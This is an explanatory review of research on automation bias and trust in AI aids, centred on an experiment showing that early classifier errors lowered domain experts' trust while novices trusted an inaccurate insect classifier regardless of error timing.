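# Automation bias in novices and experts, and the effect of early AI errors on trust

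## What automation bias and trust in AI mean, and how they are measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. Prior knowledge of the task seems to change how this bias appears. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people an insect classifier that was wrong about half the time. Participants trained in entomology who saw the errors early distrusted the classifier to the end, while novices trusted it regardless of when the errors appeared. In medicine, clinicians agree more with an AI, whether it is right or wrong, when they see its suggestion before forming their own assessment.

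Studies of these effects use "trust", "reliance" and "expert" in several senses, so numbers from different studies often cannot be compared without knowing which sense each study uses.

### From cockpits to clinics

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. In the 1990s, airlines were handing navigation, fuel planning and fault detection to computers in the hope of removing human error, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people worked with computerised flight aids. In a 1998 study of airline-style cockpits, they and their colleagues defined automation bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively seeking and weighing information. Later authors mostly use the term for the tendency to take this shortcut rather than for the resulting errors.

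The errors are either omission errors, which are missing a problem because the system did not flag it, or commission errors, which are acting on the system's wrong advice. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes an experiment with 80 students that produced many of both. In a simulated flight, each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Over 100 events, the aid failed to give a message six times and gave a wrong instruction six other times. Students made an omission error if they pressed nothing when a gauge moved into its red zone and no message appeared. They made a commission error if they pressed the button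 when the aid reported a gauge in the red, even though the gauge was in plain view and read normal.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet over the whole session they gave about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the unaided group. An aid can raise average performance while causing errors that people would rarely make without it, so a good overall score is poor evidence that automation bias is absent.

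Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, an older term. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated process, typically by someone with other tasks to do, and it shows up as late or missed detection of a malfunction. Parasuraman and Manzey, who tried to integrate research on the two in a 2010 review, treated them as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central. The overlap is mostly in omission errors, since a person who has stopped watching the gauges will miss any problem the aid fails to flag. Commission errors are harder to classify as complacency because a person may look at the gauge, notice that it contradicts the aid, and still follow the aid.

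The concept moved from aviation to clinical decision support, software that offers doctors a diagnosis, a warning or a dose. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, cites two figures from earlier reviews. In 2012, Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement in 6% to 11% of consultations, depending on the study. In 2017, Lyell and Coiera pooled studies in areas such as electrocardiogram reading and drug administration, and found that erroneous decision support raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. Both reviews predate the current generation of AI, and their studies mostly concern discrete choices such as whether to prescribe a drug.

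The broadest summary of the evidence on newer systems is the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable attitude toward AI. They also cite a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted the opinions in the text, and then the writers' own opinions, toward its suggestions. They add that the size and persistence of the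 bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. No single rate of automation bias therefore applies across settings.

In medicine, the evidence that AI support does harm is weaker than the evidence that it helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, found randomised trials in which AI support improved the detection of cancers and polyps. The studies showing that reliance on AI can impair performance were single studies or had limited designs. Sánchez selected the studies alone and purposively, so the review does not cover the field exhaustively. Still, the difference in the strength of the evidence is a reason to consider the design of each automation bias experiment as well as its main result.

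### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that the system will be right, whether the person states it or a researcher infers it. Reliance is what the person does with the system's advice. The two often rise and fall together, but a person can follow advice from a system they don't trust or ignore advice from one they do.

At the end of the session in Skitka's study, students who had the aid estimated that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time. The true figure was 94%, so they trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted. They also knew that the gauges were never wrong. Given these beliefs, they should have sided with the gauges whenever the two conflicted, but on average they sided with the aid in about two conflicts out of three.

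Trust was somewhat related to behaviour. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to follow fewer of them, but the correlation (−0.44) left about four fifths of the variation unexplained. Skitka interprets the sign the other way in her commentary, but the item asked how often the aid erred, so unless she had reversed the scale, the students who doubted the aid followed it less. The belief that the aid took over responsibility for monitoring correlated more strongly with commission errors (0.66).

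It can also be sensible to follow a system that one trusts little. Suppose a junior doctor believes that a tool is right six times in ten on a rare skin disease, and that her own guess is right four times in ten. She will report low trust and still follow the tool. In 1992, Lee and Moray described how people rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Researchers therefore need ratings of both trust in the system and self-confidence to predict reliance.

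Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The older human-factors terms for nearly the same errors are misuse and disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies these ideas to language models that use software tools, notes that false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse. One cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm, typically after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

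The usual proposed remedy is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how often the system is right. But a user with calibrated trust can still accept most of the system's wrong answers. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a user who knows this accepts its advice at random 80% of the time, her trust is perfectly calibrated. On average, she will accept 16 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 16 of the 80 right ones. To do better, she needs to tell which answers are right in each case, and that usually takes knowledge of the subject. In Sánchez's notion of calibrated reliance, which is closer to what a clinic would want, the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the system's output as one item of evidence, and checks any disagreement. Sánchez describes this as one end of a continuum, and no study has yet placed real clinicians along it.

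### What the measures capture

The simplest way to measure trust in AI is to ask people to rate it. Nourani and colleagues had participants review 40 images classified by an AI system and rate their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images. The eight ratings per person tracked how trust changed over time. They acknowledge that repeated questions about trust may alert people to the purpose of the study, and that people may use the scale differently, so one person's 5 may mean the same as another's 6.

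Asking participants to estimate the system's accuracy as a percentage removes some of this vagueness, because their estimates can be compared with its actual accuracy. The classifier in that experiment was right on 19 of the 40 images, or 47.5%, so a participant who estimated 70% was 22.5 percentage points too high. These estimates still measure belief. The experiment involved little reliance, in the sense of acting on advice, because participants rated whether the classifier's label was correct and never had to name the insect themselves.

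Measuring agreement with wrong advice comes closer to measuring behaviour. Researchers deliberately include wrong answers in the advice and count how often people accept them. Some of this agreement may be coincidental, because a person might have made the same mistake without the advice.

To tell whether the AI influenced a person's answer or the two just happened to agree, researchers need the person's answer from before the advice. In an own-assessment-first workflow, the person records an answer, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. The switching rate is the share of disagreements in which the person then adopts the AI's answer. A narrower version counts only cases in which wrong advice overturned a correct first answer, which medical papers call accepted negative consultations. Rosbach and colleagues used this measure with 28 trained pathologists, who estimated the percentage of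 tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's prediction. They found a rate of about 7%. The two-week gap stops people from simply repeating a remembered answer, but pathologists rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the changes might have happened without the AI.

For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

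If a doctor first estimates 40%, the AI's figure is 60% and her final answer is 50%, the weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the AI's figure. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. A negative value means she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means she moved past it. When the advice equals the first estimate, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined, so cases where the doctor and the AI agree from the start are excluded.

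Rosbach and colleagues report that people move about 30% of the way toward outside advice on average, and that general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%. A weight near 0.5, or moving about halfway, is generally reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. Many researchers change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, which simplifies the statistics but hides the people who moved away from the advice. An alternative formula divides the size of the person's shift by the sum of that shift and the remaining distance to the advice. It always gives a number between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the shift. For example, if two doctors first estimate 40 and the AI advises 60, final answers of 45 and 30 both score 0.25, although only the first doctor moved toward the advice.

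Researchers often treat the weight of advice as a sign of anchoring, which is the pull of an initial answer on the final one. The anchor can be the AI's figure or the person's own. A low weight may mean that the doctor was soundly sceptical or that she clung to her first guess. The formula also leaves out the true value, so it doesn't show whether her answer became more accurate. In the example, moving from 40 to 50 halved her error if the true value is 60, but made a correct answer wrong by ten points if it is 40.

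### One hundred cases in four cells

For yes-or-no questions, researchers can directly count right and wrong answers. In an invented example, a doctor judges 100 scans for a tumour, recording each answer before she sees the AI's. Her initial answers are right for 75 scans, and the AI's are right for 80.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | Keeps her answer in all 65 | 65 |
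| Right | Wrong | 10 | Switches in 4 (over-reliance), keeps her answer in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | Switches in 9 (useful correction), keeps her answer in 6 (under-reliance) | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in all 10 | 0 |

She ends with 80 right answers, five more than she got alone and the same number as the AI got alone. If she had switched to the AI's answer whenever it was right, and only then, she would have got 90 right. She lost four cases to over-reliance and six to under-reliance, but the improvement from 75 to 80 doesn't show either loss.

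The same four cases of over-reliance can also be reported as 4% of all scans, about 5% of the scans that she first got right, or 40% of the scans where she was right and the AI was wrong. One paper may therefore report a low rate and another an alarming one for the same behaviour, because they divided by different totals. Her overall switching rate, 13 out of 25 disagreements, combines nine good changes with four bad ones, so it can't be used to assess her judgement unless the two are counted separately.

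Here, the rate of agreement with wrong advice overstates the AI's influence on her. The AI was wrong on 20 scans, and her final answer matched it on 14 of them, or 70%. But she had made the same mistake on ten of those 14 before she saw the advice, so she switched to the AI's wrong answer on only four.

In a suggestion-first workflow, the person sees the AI's answer before recording their own, so the first column of the table does not exist. The researcher sees the 14 matches but cannot divide them into four and ten, and can only compare groups. If similar doctors without the AI get ten of those 20 scans wrong, and doctors who see the AI's wrong answer first get 14 wrong, the difference of four estimates the effect of the advice. This estimate is an average, so it does not identify which doctors were misled by the advice, or on which scans. It also depends on the groups being alike, so random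 assignment matters a great deal in these studies. Skitka's count of omission errors, 2.44 against 0.18, is such a comparison. Her count of commission errors had no baseline of this kind, because students without an aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

### Who counts as an expert

A domain expert is someone trained in the subject of the task, as opposed to AI, and a novice has little or no training in that subject. Researchers define the two groups differently. For Nourani and colleagues, "experienced" meant at least one year of university coursework in entomology, and the novices were university students, most of them in computing. Rosbach and colleagues recruited only trained pathologists and compared them by length of professional experience. Dreiseitl and Binder also compared doctors with other doctors, and found in 2005 that the less experienced ones more readily revised a diagnosis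 when the software disagreed. Some medical papers call trainees "novices", though a trainee radiologist may know far more about scans than a student with a year of entomology knows about insects.

Other studies ask participants to rate their own expertise. Nourani and colleagues had participants rate their familiarity with entomology from 1 to 7 to check the division into novices and experts, and the two groups' ratings differed greatly. They warn, however, that novices tend to overrate their knowledge and experts tend to underrate it. Confidence is also an unreliable measure of skill, and its relationship to reliance on AI depends on when it is measured. In Rosbach's study, pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but higher confidence during the AI-assisted round was associated with more reliance, possibly because agreeing with the system made people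 more confident.

These differences matter because trust may depend on the ability to spot the AI's errors rather than on expertise in general. Nourani and colleagues suggest that their novices trusted the classifier because they could not see its errors, and that novices able to judge the errors might have behaved as the experts did. If so, the experience people need depends on how hard the errors are to see. A year of coursework is enough to spot a mislabelled butterfly, but someone with twenty years of practice may still miss an AI's subtle mistake on a scan.

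## The insect-identification experiment on early errors

When Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey demonstrated algorithm aversion in 2015, they did not look at whether the algorithm's mistakes came early or late. Nourani and colleagues had earlier found that first impressions change how people rely on an intelligent system, but they had not compared experts with novices. Their insect experiment examined both the timing of errors and expertise. They predicted that the order of right and wrong answers would affect only experts. They expected experts who saw correct answers first to trust the system more on average, and those who saw errors first to keep mistrusting it even after it improved.

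### Design

The researchers chose entomology because they wanted a subject in which an untrained person could catch some errors and a trained person could catch many more. An entomologist on the team photographed 40 arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) from families found in the United States, where they ran the study. Some were easy to recognise, such as a desert tarantula, and others were hard, such as a scentless plant bug.

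The classifier was simulated. The entomologist wrote the labels, and the team set the accuracy by making 19 of them right and 21 wrong. One wrong label, for example, called a metalmark butterfly a brown argus butterfly. Each photograph also came with a saliency map, an overlay that highlights the parts of an image a classifier used to reach its answer. Software normally computes this map from the model, but in this study the entomologist marked in blue the parts she would use to identify the animal.

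The team recruited 116 people, seeking novices and experts separately. The experts were students and practitioners in entomology or related fields. The researchers dropped five participants because of data collection errors or because their closing comments suggested that they had not paid attention. Among the 111 who remained, 28 experts and 28 novices saw all the correct labels first, and 27 experts and 28 novices saw all the wrong labels first.

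Participants worked online for about 20 minutes. For each image, they rated on five-point scales whether the highlighted explanation suited the system's answer and how confident they were that the answer was correct. Their instructions were to use their best judgement and to consult the explanation if they did not know the animal. After every five images, they also rated their trust, based on everything they had seen so far. The labels changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, near the middle of the session, so in nearly every block of five images the labels were all right or all wrong.

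| Trust rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels in the preceding five images, correct-first order | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct labels in the preceding five images, wrong-first order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the end, participants filled in a longer trust questionnaire and estimated the system's accuracy as a percentage. They also described in their own words how its accuracy and their trust had changed.

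### Results

Nourani and colleagues analysed each measure with a two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effect of expertise, the effect of order and the interaction between them. The main question was whether order affected experts and novices differently, which the interaction tests. An F value near 1 is roughly what chance alone would produce, and a larger value is stronger evidence of a real difference.

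| Measure | F for expertise | F for order | F for interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight trust ratings | 39.07 | 17.66 | 26.14 |
| Last trust rating minus the first | 17.58 | 39.02 | 39.02 |
| Error in the estimated accuracy | 76.88 | 14.48 | 13.13 |
| Trust questionnaire at the end | 87.84 | 3.75 (p = 0.055) | 2.10 (p = 0.149) |

All the values without a p value in the table had p below 0.001, with 1 and 107 degrees of freedom.

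For average trust, the interaction between expertise and order was F(1,107) = 26.14. It accounts for about a fifth of the variation left after removing their separate effects, which is large for a psychology experiment. The paper shows the group averages only in charts and does not give exact differences in scale points.

The researchers then compared average trust over the whole session between each pair of the four groups. Three of the six pairs differed significantly, and all three included the experts who saw errors first. These experts trusted the system less than the correct-first experts and both groups of novices did. The correct-first experts did not differ significantly from the novices, so expertise alone did not produce distrust.

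That average doesn't show how much trust changed during the session. The correct-first experts started with high trust and lost it as the errors appeared, and their ratings changed significantly more than those of any other group. The wrong-first experts started with low trust, which rose only slightly even though the last 19 labels they saw were all correct. Some of the gap in average trust between the two expert groups would appear even without bias, because a person who weighed every image equally would also give higher ratings early in the correct-first order.

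Among novices, order made no significant difference to average trust or to the change in trust. The F value for the interaction is larger than the value for order, so the novices' average trust must have differed in the opposite direction from the experts', with slightly higher trust among novices who saw errors first. The F values also suggest that this gap was about a tenth of the gap between the two groups of experts.

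The paper prints the same F value, 39.02, for order and for the interaction in the analysis of change in trust. This may be a copying mistake, but the two values would also match if trust changed by the same average amount in both groups of novices, so that the whole effect of order came from the experts.

The experts' written comments fit the ratings. Of the 28 correct-first experts, 21 wrote that their trust was high at first and then fell. The 27 wrong-first experts were more divided. Eight described a slight rise in trust, 11 described strong distrust throughout, and 5 said that their trust fell, even though the system had become more accurate. One participant noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous". Another wrote that they grew more certain during the test that they were right to distrust it. Nourani and colleagues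 report these counts only for experts, so it is unclear how novices would have described their trust.

The percentage estimates are a cleaner test of whether first impressions lasted, because participants gave them at the end, when everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders. Experts tended to overestimate it if they saw correct labels first and underestimate it if they saw errors first, and the two expert groups' estimates differed significantly (p < 0.001). The correct-first experts gave higher estimates even though the last 21 labels they saw were all wrong, so their early impression still influenced their view of the system after their trust had fallen.

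The questionnaire at the end supports the main finding less clearly. Experts reported much less trust than novices, but neither the effect of order nor its interaction with expertise was significant, though the effect of order came close. One likely reason is that the correct-first experts answered the questionnaire just after a long run of errors, when their trust had dropped. It is therefore unclear whether early errors made experts trust the system less after the full session than late errors did. Comparing the eighth trust rating alone would have tested this directly, but the paper does not report that comparison.

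Experts lost trust when they saw errors, whether early or late. Early errors kept their trust low for most of the session and lowered their final estimate of the system's accuracy. Novices trusted the system more than it deserved, and their trust did not depend on when the errors came. These results do not support the broader claim that experts distrust AI and novices trust it blindly.

### Limits of the experiment

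Because participants only judged labels, the experiment measured trust more than reliance. Nourani and colleagues write that experts with a bad first impression were unwilling to use the system in future, but they base this on the written comments and did not offer anyone a choice between using the system and working without it.

Participants rated their confidence in every label, so comparing the ratings for right and wrong labels would show how well each group could tell them apart. The researchers included the ratings mainly to make people look at each label and explanation, and the paper doesn't report this comparison. So the idea that novices trusted the classifier because they missed its errors is plausible but untested in this study.

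The order of the errors was also extreme. Few users of a real classifier would see 21 wrong answers in a row, or 19 right answers followed by only errors. Nourani and colleagues deliberately chose these sequences as opposite cases. The strong contrast makes an effect easier to detect, but it gives little idea of how much one or two early mistakes would matter in a system whose errors are scattered.

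The system in the experiment was also unlike most tools that professionals would agree to use. Its accuracy was only 47.5%, so distrusting it was reasonable. A classifier with 95% accuracy would make about two errors in 40 images, and an expert who distrusted it after those two would be making a serious mistake. The results therefore show that early errors can lower experts' trust, but not that such errors make experts reject good systems.

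The entomologist drew the saliency maps to highlight the features an expert would look at, even when the label was wrong. A novice who followed the instructions and consulted the map for an unfamiliar insect would then have seen sensible body parts highlighted next to a false name, which could have raised novices' trust. In 2019, Papenmeier and colleagues had found that good explanations could not trick users into trusting a poor classifier, but Nourani and colleagues suggest that novices can be more vulnerable when a task requires specialist knowledge. Every participant saw the maps, so separating their effect from that of missing knowledge would have required another group of novices who saw only the labels.

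The novices and experts also differed in more than their knowledge of insects. Most of the novices were computing students, who may have had their own expectations of how an image classifier behaves. The researchers asked everyone how familiar they were with machine learning, but the analyses they report do not adjust for it. Because the researchers controlled the order of the labels, they can attribute differences between the two orders to order more confidently than they can attribute differences between experts and novices to knowledge of insects.

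Finally, the study lasted a single session, and participants did not learn which labels were wrong. Experts who saw the errors first had only a few minutes to regain trust, and novices had no chance to learn from mistakes they had missed. In a workplace, a biologist might use the same tool for months and learn of some of its errors when a colleague checked the specimen. The classifier's answers were also clearly right or wrong, and Nourani and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to tasks such as recommendation, where a "wrong" suggestion is often hard to define.

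### Replication and related evidence

No direct replication of the experiment appears to have been published. The closest related study, *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), came from an overlapping team and tested first impressions with a cooking-related task that needed no special training. The team first presented the findings in 2020 and 2021, so the study dates from the same period as the insect experiment and was not a later attempt to confirm it.

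The 110 students in the final analysis used a tool that searched cooking videos for actions and objects, such as someone cutting a carrot. They had to work out whether the kitchen staff had followed a list of rules. Unlike the insect classifier, the tool ran on a trained model. Four of the rules involved things it detected well, and another four involved things it detected badly. Some students started with the tool's strengths and others with its weaknesses. About half of all the students also saw explanations of the tool's answers.

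Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules than students who saw its strengths first (F(1,106) = 6.55, p below 0.05). The effect was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation, compared with a fifth in the insect experiment on the same kind of measure. However, the students who saw the weaknesses first also underestimated how well the tool detected the things it was good at. Explanations did not significantly change the number of mistakes.

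These students had no special training, yet the order in which they saw the tool's strengths and weaknesses affected them. The cooking study contradicts any general rule that novices are insensitive to first impressions. But it fits Nourani and colleagues' concession that novices able to judge the errors might respond as experts did. Anyone can see whether a video shows a carrot, but it takes some training to see that a butterfly has the wrong name.

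One detail of the cooking study indirectly supports this. Order did not change the students' estimates of how well the tool detected the things it was bad at. The researchers suspect that students overlooked many of these failures, because a video that the tool had wrongly left out was buried in a long list of videos that did not match the search. The cooking study had no expert group, and it counted mistakes in a task, whereas the insect experiment asked for ratings of trust, so their results cannot be compared closely.

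*When Algorithms Err* reports two other experiments with the general public, which measured reliance on a predictive algorithm after a substantial error. Here too, the effect depended on whether the error came when people first started using the algorithm or after long use. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a page summarising Antino Kim's research on error timing, reports that early errors reduce trust more, even if the system is accurate afterwards, while users generally forgive errors that come later in a session.

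In a longer experiment, reported in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) had 201 people search for housing in three sessions within a week. In each task, only one of 12 houses met all the requirements, and participants could ask an intelligent system to suggest a house. The researchers varied from session to session whether the system's advice was right or wrong. First impressions strongly influenced trust, but trust recovered, and even improved significantly, when accurate sessions followed a faulty first one.

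Tolmeijer and colleagues did not compare experts with novices, and their participants could open a suggested house and check it against the requirements before accepting it, so their result does not necessarily refute the insect experiment. Still, it makes it risky to assume that the experts' distrust would have lasted beyond the 20 minutes in which Nourani and colleagues measured it.

A study of a more accurate classifier complicates the emphasis on early errors. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 online participants to act as military operators or social media moderators. Each person saw 14 images, and the classifier either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm, which came first, last or at a random point. Trust depended on the timing and severity of the error as well as on accuracy.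 Freel and colleagues connect the result to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events more weight than earlier ones, and warn that designers could raise trust by arranging for a sequence to end well.

In the insect experiment, a final run of 19 correct answers did little to restore the trust of experts who had first seen 21 errors. The two findings can both be true because one false alarm among 13 correct answers makes a much weaker first impression than a long series of mistakes. Freel and colleagues also asked participants about their trust only once, after the last image, when a late error was the most recent thing they had seen. Neither study shows how domain experts respond when a mostly accurate system makes a single early mistake, which they are more likely to encounter at work.

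## Why early errors weigh so heavily on experts

Some of the gap in average trust between the two groups of experts would have appeared even without bias. We can judge how much by working out how much the trust of two unbiased observers would have differed.

### What an unbiased observer would conclude

Imagine an observer who recognises every right and wrong label, gives each one equal weight, and estimates the classifier's accuracy like this:

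estimate = (correct labels seen + 1) / (labels seen + 2)

This formula is known as Laplace's rule of succession. The added 1 and 2 start the observer at a neutral 0.5 and stop the first few labels from pushing the estimate all the way to 0 or 1. It is only an illustration, since nobody in the experiment calculated anything like it. For the two orders in which Nourani and colleagues showed the 40 labels, it gives these estimates at the eight points where participants rated their trust:

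| Labels seen | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels first | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Errors first | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Both observers finish at 0.48, but their eight estimates average 0.75 for one and 0.21 for the other. A large gap in average trust can therefore arise without bias, so the gap between the two groups of experts is weak evidence that early errors distorted their judgement.

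The change over the session is more informative. The estimate falls by 0.38 in the correct-first order and rises by 0.33, from 0.14 to 0.48, in the errors-first order. If trust ratings on the seven-point scale had changed in proportion to the estimate, the errors-first experts would have gained two points and the correct-first experts lost slightly more than two. The correct-first experts lost a lot of trust, but the errors-first experts regained very little.

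Even this could reflect reasonable judgment, because trust need not rise in proportion to accuracy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 article on automated aids, reports that an aid may do more harm than good when its reliability is below about 70% to 75%. An expert who considers a classifier useless below 70% would give it a low rating after every block in the errors-first order, because its estimated accuracy never comes near 70%. In the correct-first order, the same expert would start with high ratings and lower them once the estimate fell below 70%, at the 27th label.

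The final accuracy estimates are harder to attribute to different standards for a useful system, because participants gave a percentage. Both observers in the illustration would answer 48%, but the correct-first experts gave significantly higher estimates than the errors-first experts.

Experts gave lower accuracy estimates when the classifier's errors came first, so the early labels influenced them more than the later ones. They might have suspected, correctly, that its accuracy changed halfway through, but that would have had the opposite effect. An observer who used only the last 20 labels would put the accuracy at 0.91 in the errors-first order and 0.05 in the correct-first order.

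### How a first impression could outlast the evidence

At least four habits could explain why early errors weigh so heavily on experts. Experts may give failures more weight than successes, interpret later labels in light of an early verdict, stop paying attention after a bad start, or regard some errors as so absurd that no later success makes up for them. The same formula shows how some of these habits would affect the final estimate, using invented numbers of misread and overlooked labels.

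| What the observer does | Final estimate, correct labels first | Final estimate, errors first |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs every label equally | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Counts each error three times | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Misreads six later labels to fit the first impression | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Overlooks ten of the last 19 labels after a bad start | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The real experts tended to overestimate the accuracy in one order and underestimate it in the other. Of these four observers, only the one who misreads later labels does the same.

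**Failures that count for more.** The idea that failures weigh more than successes has the most support from research on automation. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built it into a model that predicts a person's trust from a machine's record. They describe trust at each moment with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1, and take its mean as the predicted trust:

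trust = (a + s × successes) / (a + b + s × successes + f × failures)

Here a and b represent the person's attitude before the first task, s is the weight of a success and f is the weight of a failure. If all four equal 1, the result is the unbiased estimate above. If f is 3 and the others stay at 1, predicted trust in the correct-first order falls from 0.86 after five labels to 0.24 after 40. In the errors-first order, it rises only from 0.06 to 0.24. This looks much like the experts' ratings, which fell sharply in the correct-first group and recovered little in the errors-first group.

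But both orders still end at 0.24, because the formula uses only the total numbers of successes and failures. Unequal weights can therefore explain why trust recovered so little, but not why the final accuracy estimates depended on order. Unequal weights would also have made the correct-first experts underestimate the classifier.

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Each person steered four drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, helped by alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants reported their trust after each of 100 trials. For most people, failures had a larger fitted weight than successes. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models.

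Guo and Yang's model did not fit everyone. The trust of some people, whom they call "oscillators", rose and fell in a way that the record of alerts did not explain. Four others, whom they call "disbelievers", reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang also assume that a machine's reliability stays constant, so they did not test the model on a sudden change like the insect classifier's.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also found, in an experiment with 75 participants and 40 trials, that failures shift trust more than successes do. Even an unbiased observer would show some of this asymmetry. After ten correct labels, one more raises such an observer's estimate of the machine's accuracy from 0.917 to 0.923, while an error lowers it to 0.846, a change 11 times as large. When a machine is mostly right, an error is more surprising and so carries more information. To show that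 people give failures too much weight, researchers need to estimate the weights people give to successes and failures, as Guo and Yang did.

Experts may give early errors extra weight because they expect a machine to be flawless, an expectation psychologists call the "perfect automation" schema. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that this may be why people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. The schema does not fit the correct-first experts, who overestimated the classifier despite having just seen 21 errors.

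**People interpret later labels in light of an early verdict.** In their cooking study, Nourani and colleagues link first impressions to confirmation bias, the tendency to collect information that fits an assumption and pass over information that could refute it. They cite Lighthall and Vazquez-Guillamet, who argued that people tend to rely on a decision they have already made instead of reasoning afresh.

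Some of the insect photographs showed animals that are hard to identify, so even a trained person must have been unsure about some of the labels. An expert who has just seen 21 wrong labels may well take a doubtful one for another mistake, while an expert who has seen 19 right ones may accept the same label. Six labels misjudged this way in each order would be enough to produce estimates of 0.33 and 0.62. Such misjudgments would also explain why five of the errors-first experts said that their trust fell while the classifier was improving.

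However, experts could have judged every label correctly and still given the early ones too much weight in their final estimate. If the first 20 labels count double, the final estimates are 0.63 with correct labels first and 0.32 with errors first, almost the same as with six misread labels. Participants' ratings of each label could distinguish between the two explanations. If experts misread later labels, their confidence in the same hard label should depend on whether it followed a good or a bad start, while their confidence in easy labels should hardly change. If they only gave the early labels too much weight, the start should not affect their confidence in either hard or easy labels.

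People who decide early that a system is useless may stop checking it and so miss any improvement. Researchers at Dalhousie University proposed this explanation after an experiment in which an aid became perfectly reliable but did not regain its users' trust. They suggest that users quickly learned that their own judgement was better than the aid's, and then became less and less likely to check its performance.

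Withdrawn attention probably played a smaller part in the insect experiment, where participants had to rate every label and explanation before moving on. Some of the errors-first experts also noticed the improvement. Withdrawn attention could explain why errors-first experts underestimated the classifier, but not why correct-first experts overestimated it.

Experts can also tell how bad an error is. A novice may not notice that a butterfly has been misnamed, and if they do, one wrong name seems as bad as another. An entomologist may see one wrong name as an understandable confusion and another as a mistake no competent person would make. The expert who called the classifier's errors "too scandalous" was still aware of its successes but no longer thought they mattered.

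Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson reported a similar effect in 2006, in which people lose trust in an aid that fails on tasks they find easy. Experts find more tasks easy, so they will see more of these failures. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, describes trust as based partly on analysis and partly on analogy and feeling, so a single outrageous mistake could outweigh a good record.

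The absurdity of an error does not by itself explain why its timing matters, though, because an absurd mistake should seem just as absurd at the end of the session as at the start. An early one could matter more if it leads the expert to a firm verdict before there is any evidence in the AI's favor. Absurd errors would then add to the effect of an early verdict on how experts interpret the later labels. This combination best fits the ratings, the final estimates and the comments, but no experiment has isolated it.

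### Timing and order in people without special training

Of the studies discussed here, only Nourani, King and Ragan's insect experiment compared domain experts with novices. The other experiments on order and timing used students or online workers, often on tasks that anyone could do, so they can help test the proposed explanations but can't show how experts differ from novices.

In the cooking study, students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to automation bias. They did not measure how often students accepted a particular wrong answer, so this is an inference from the number of mistakes and from what students said about the explanations. Among students who had explanations, those who saw the strengths first reported using the explanations more.

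The students who saw the tool's weaknesses first apparently relied more on themselves. They underestimated its strengths (F(1,106) = 6.24) and were less confident in those estimates (F(1,106) = 3.94).

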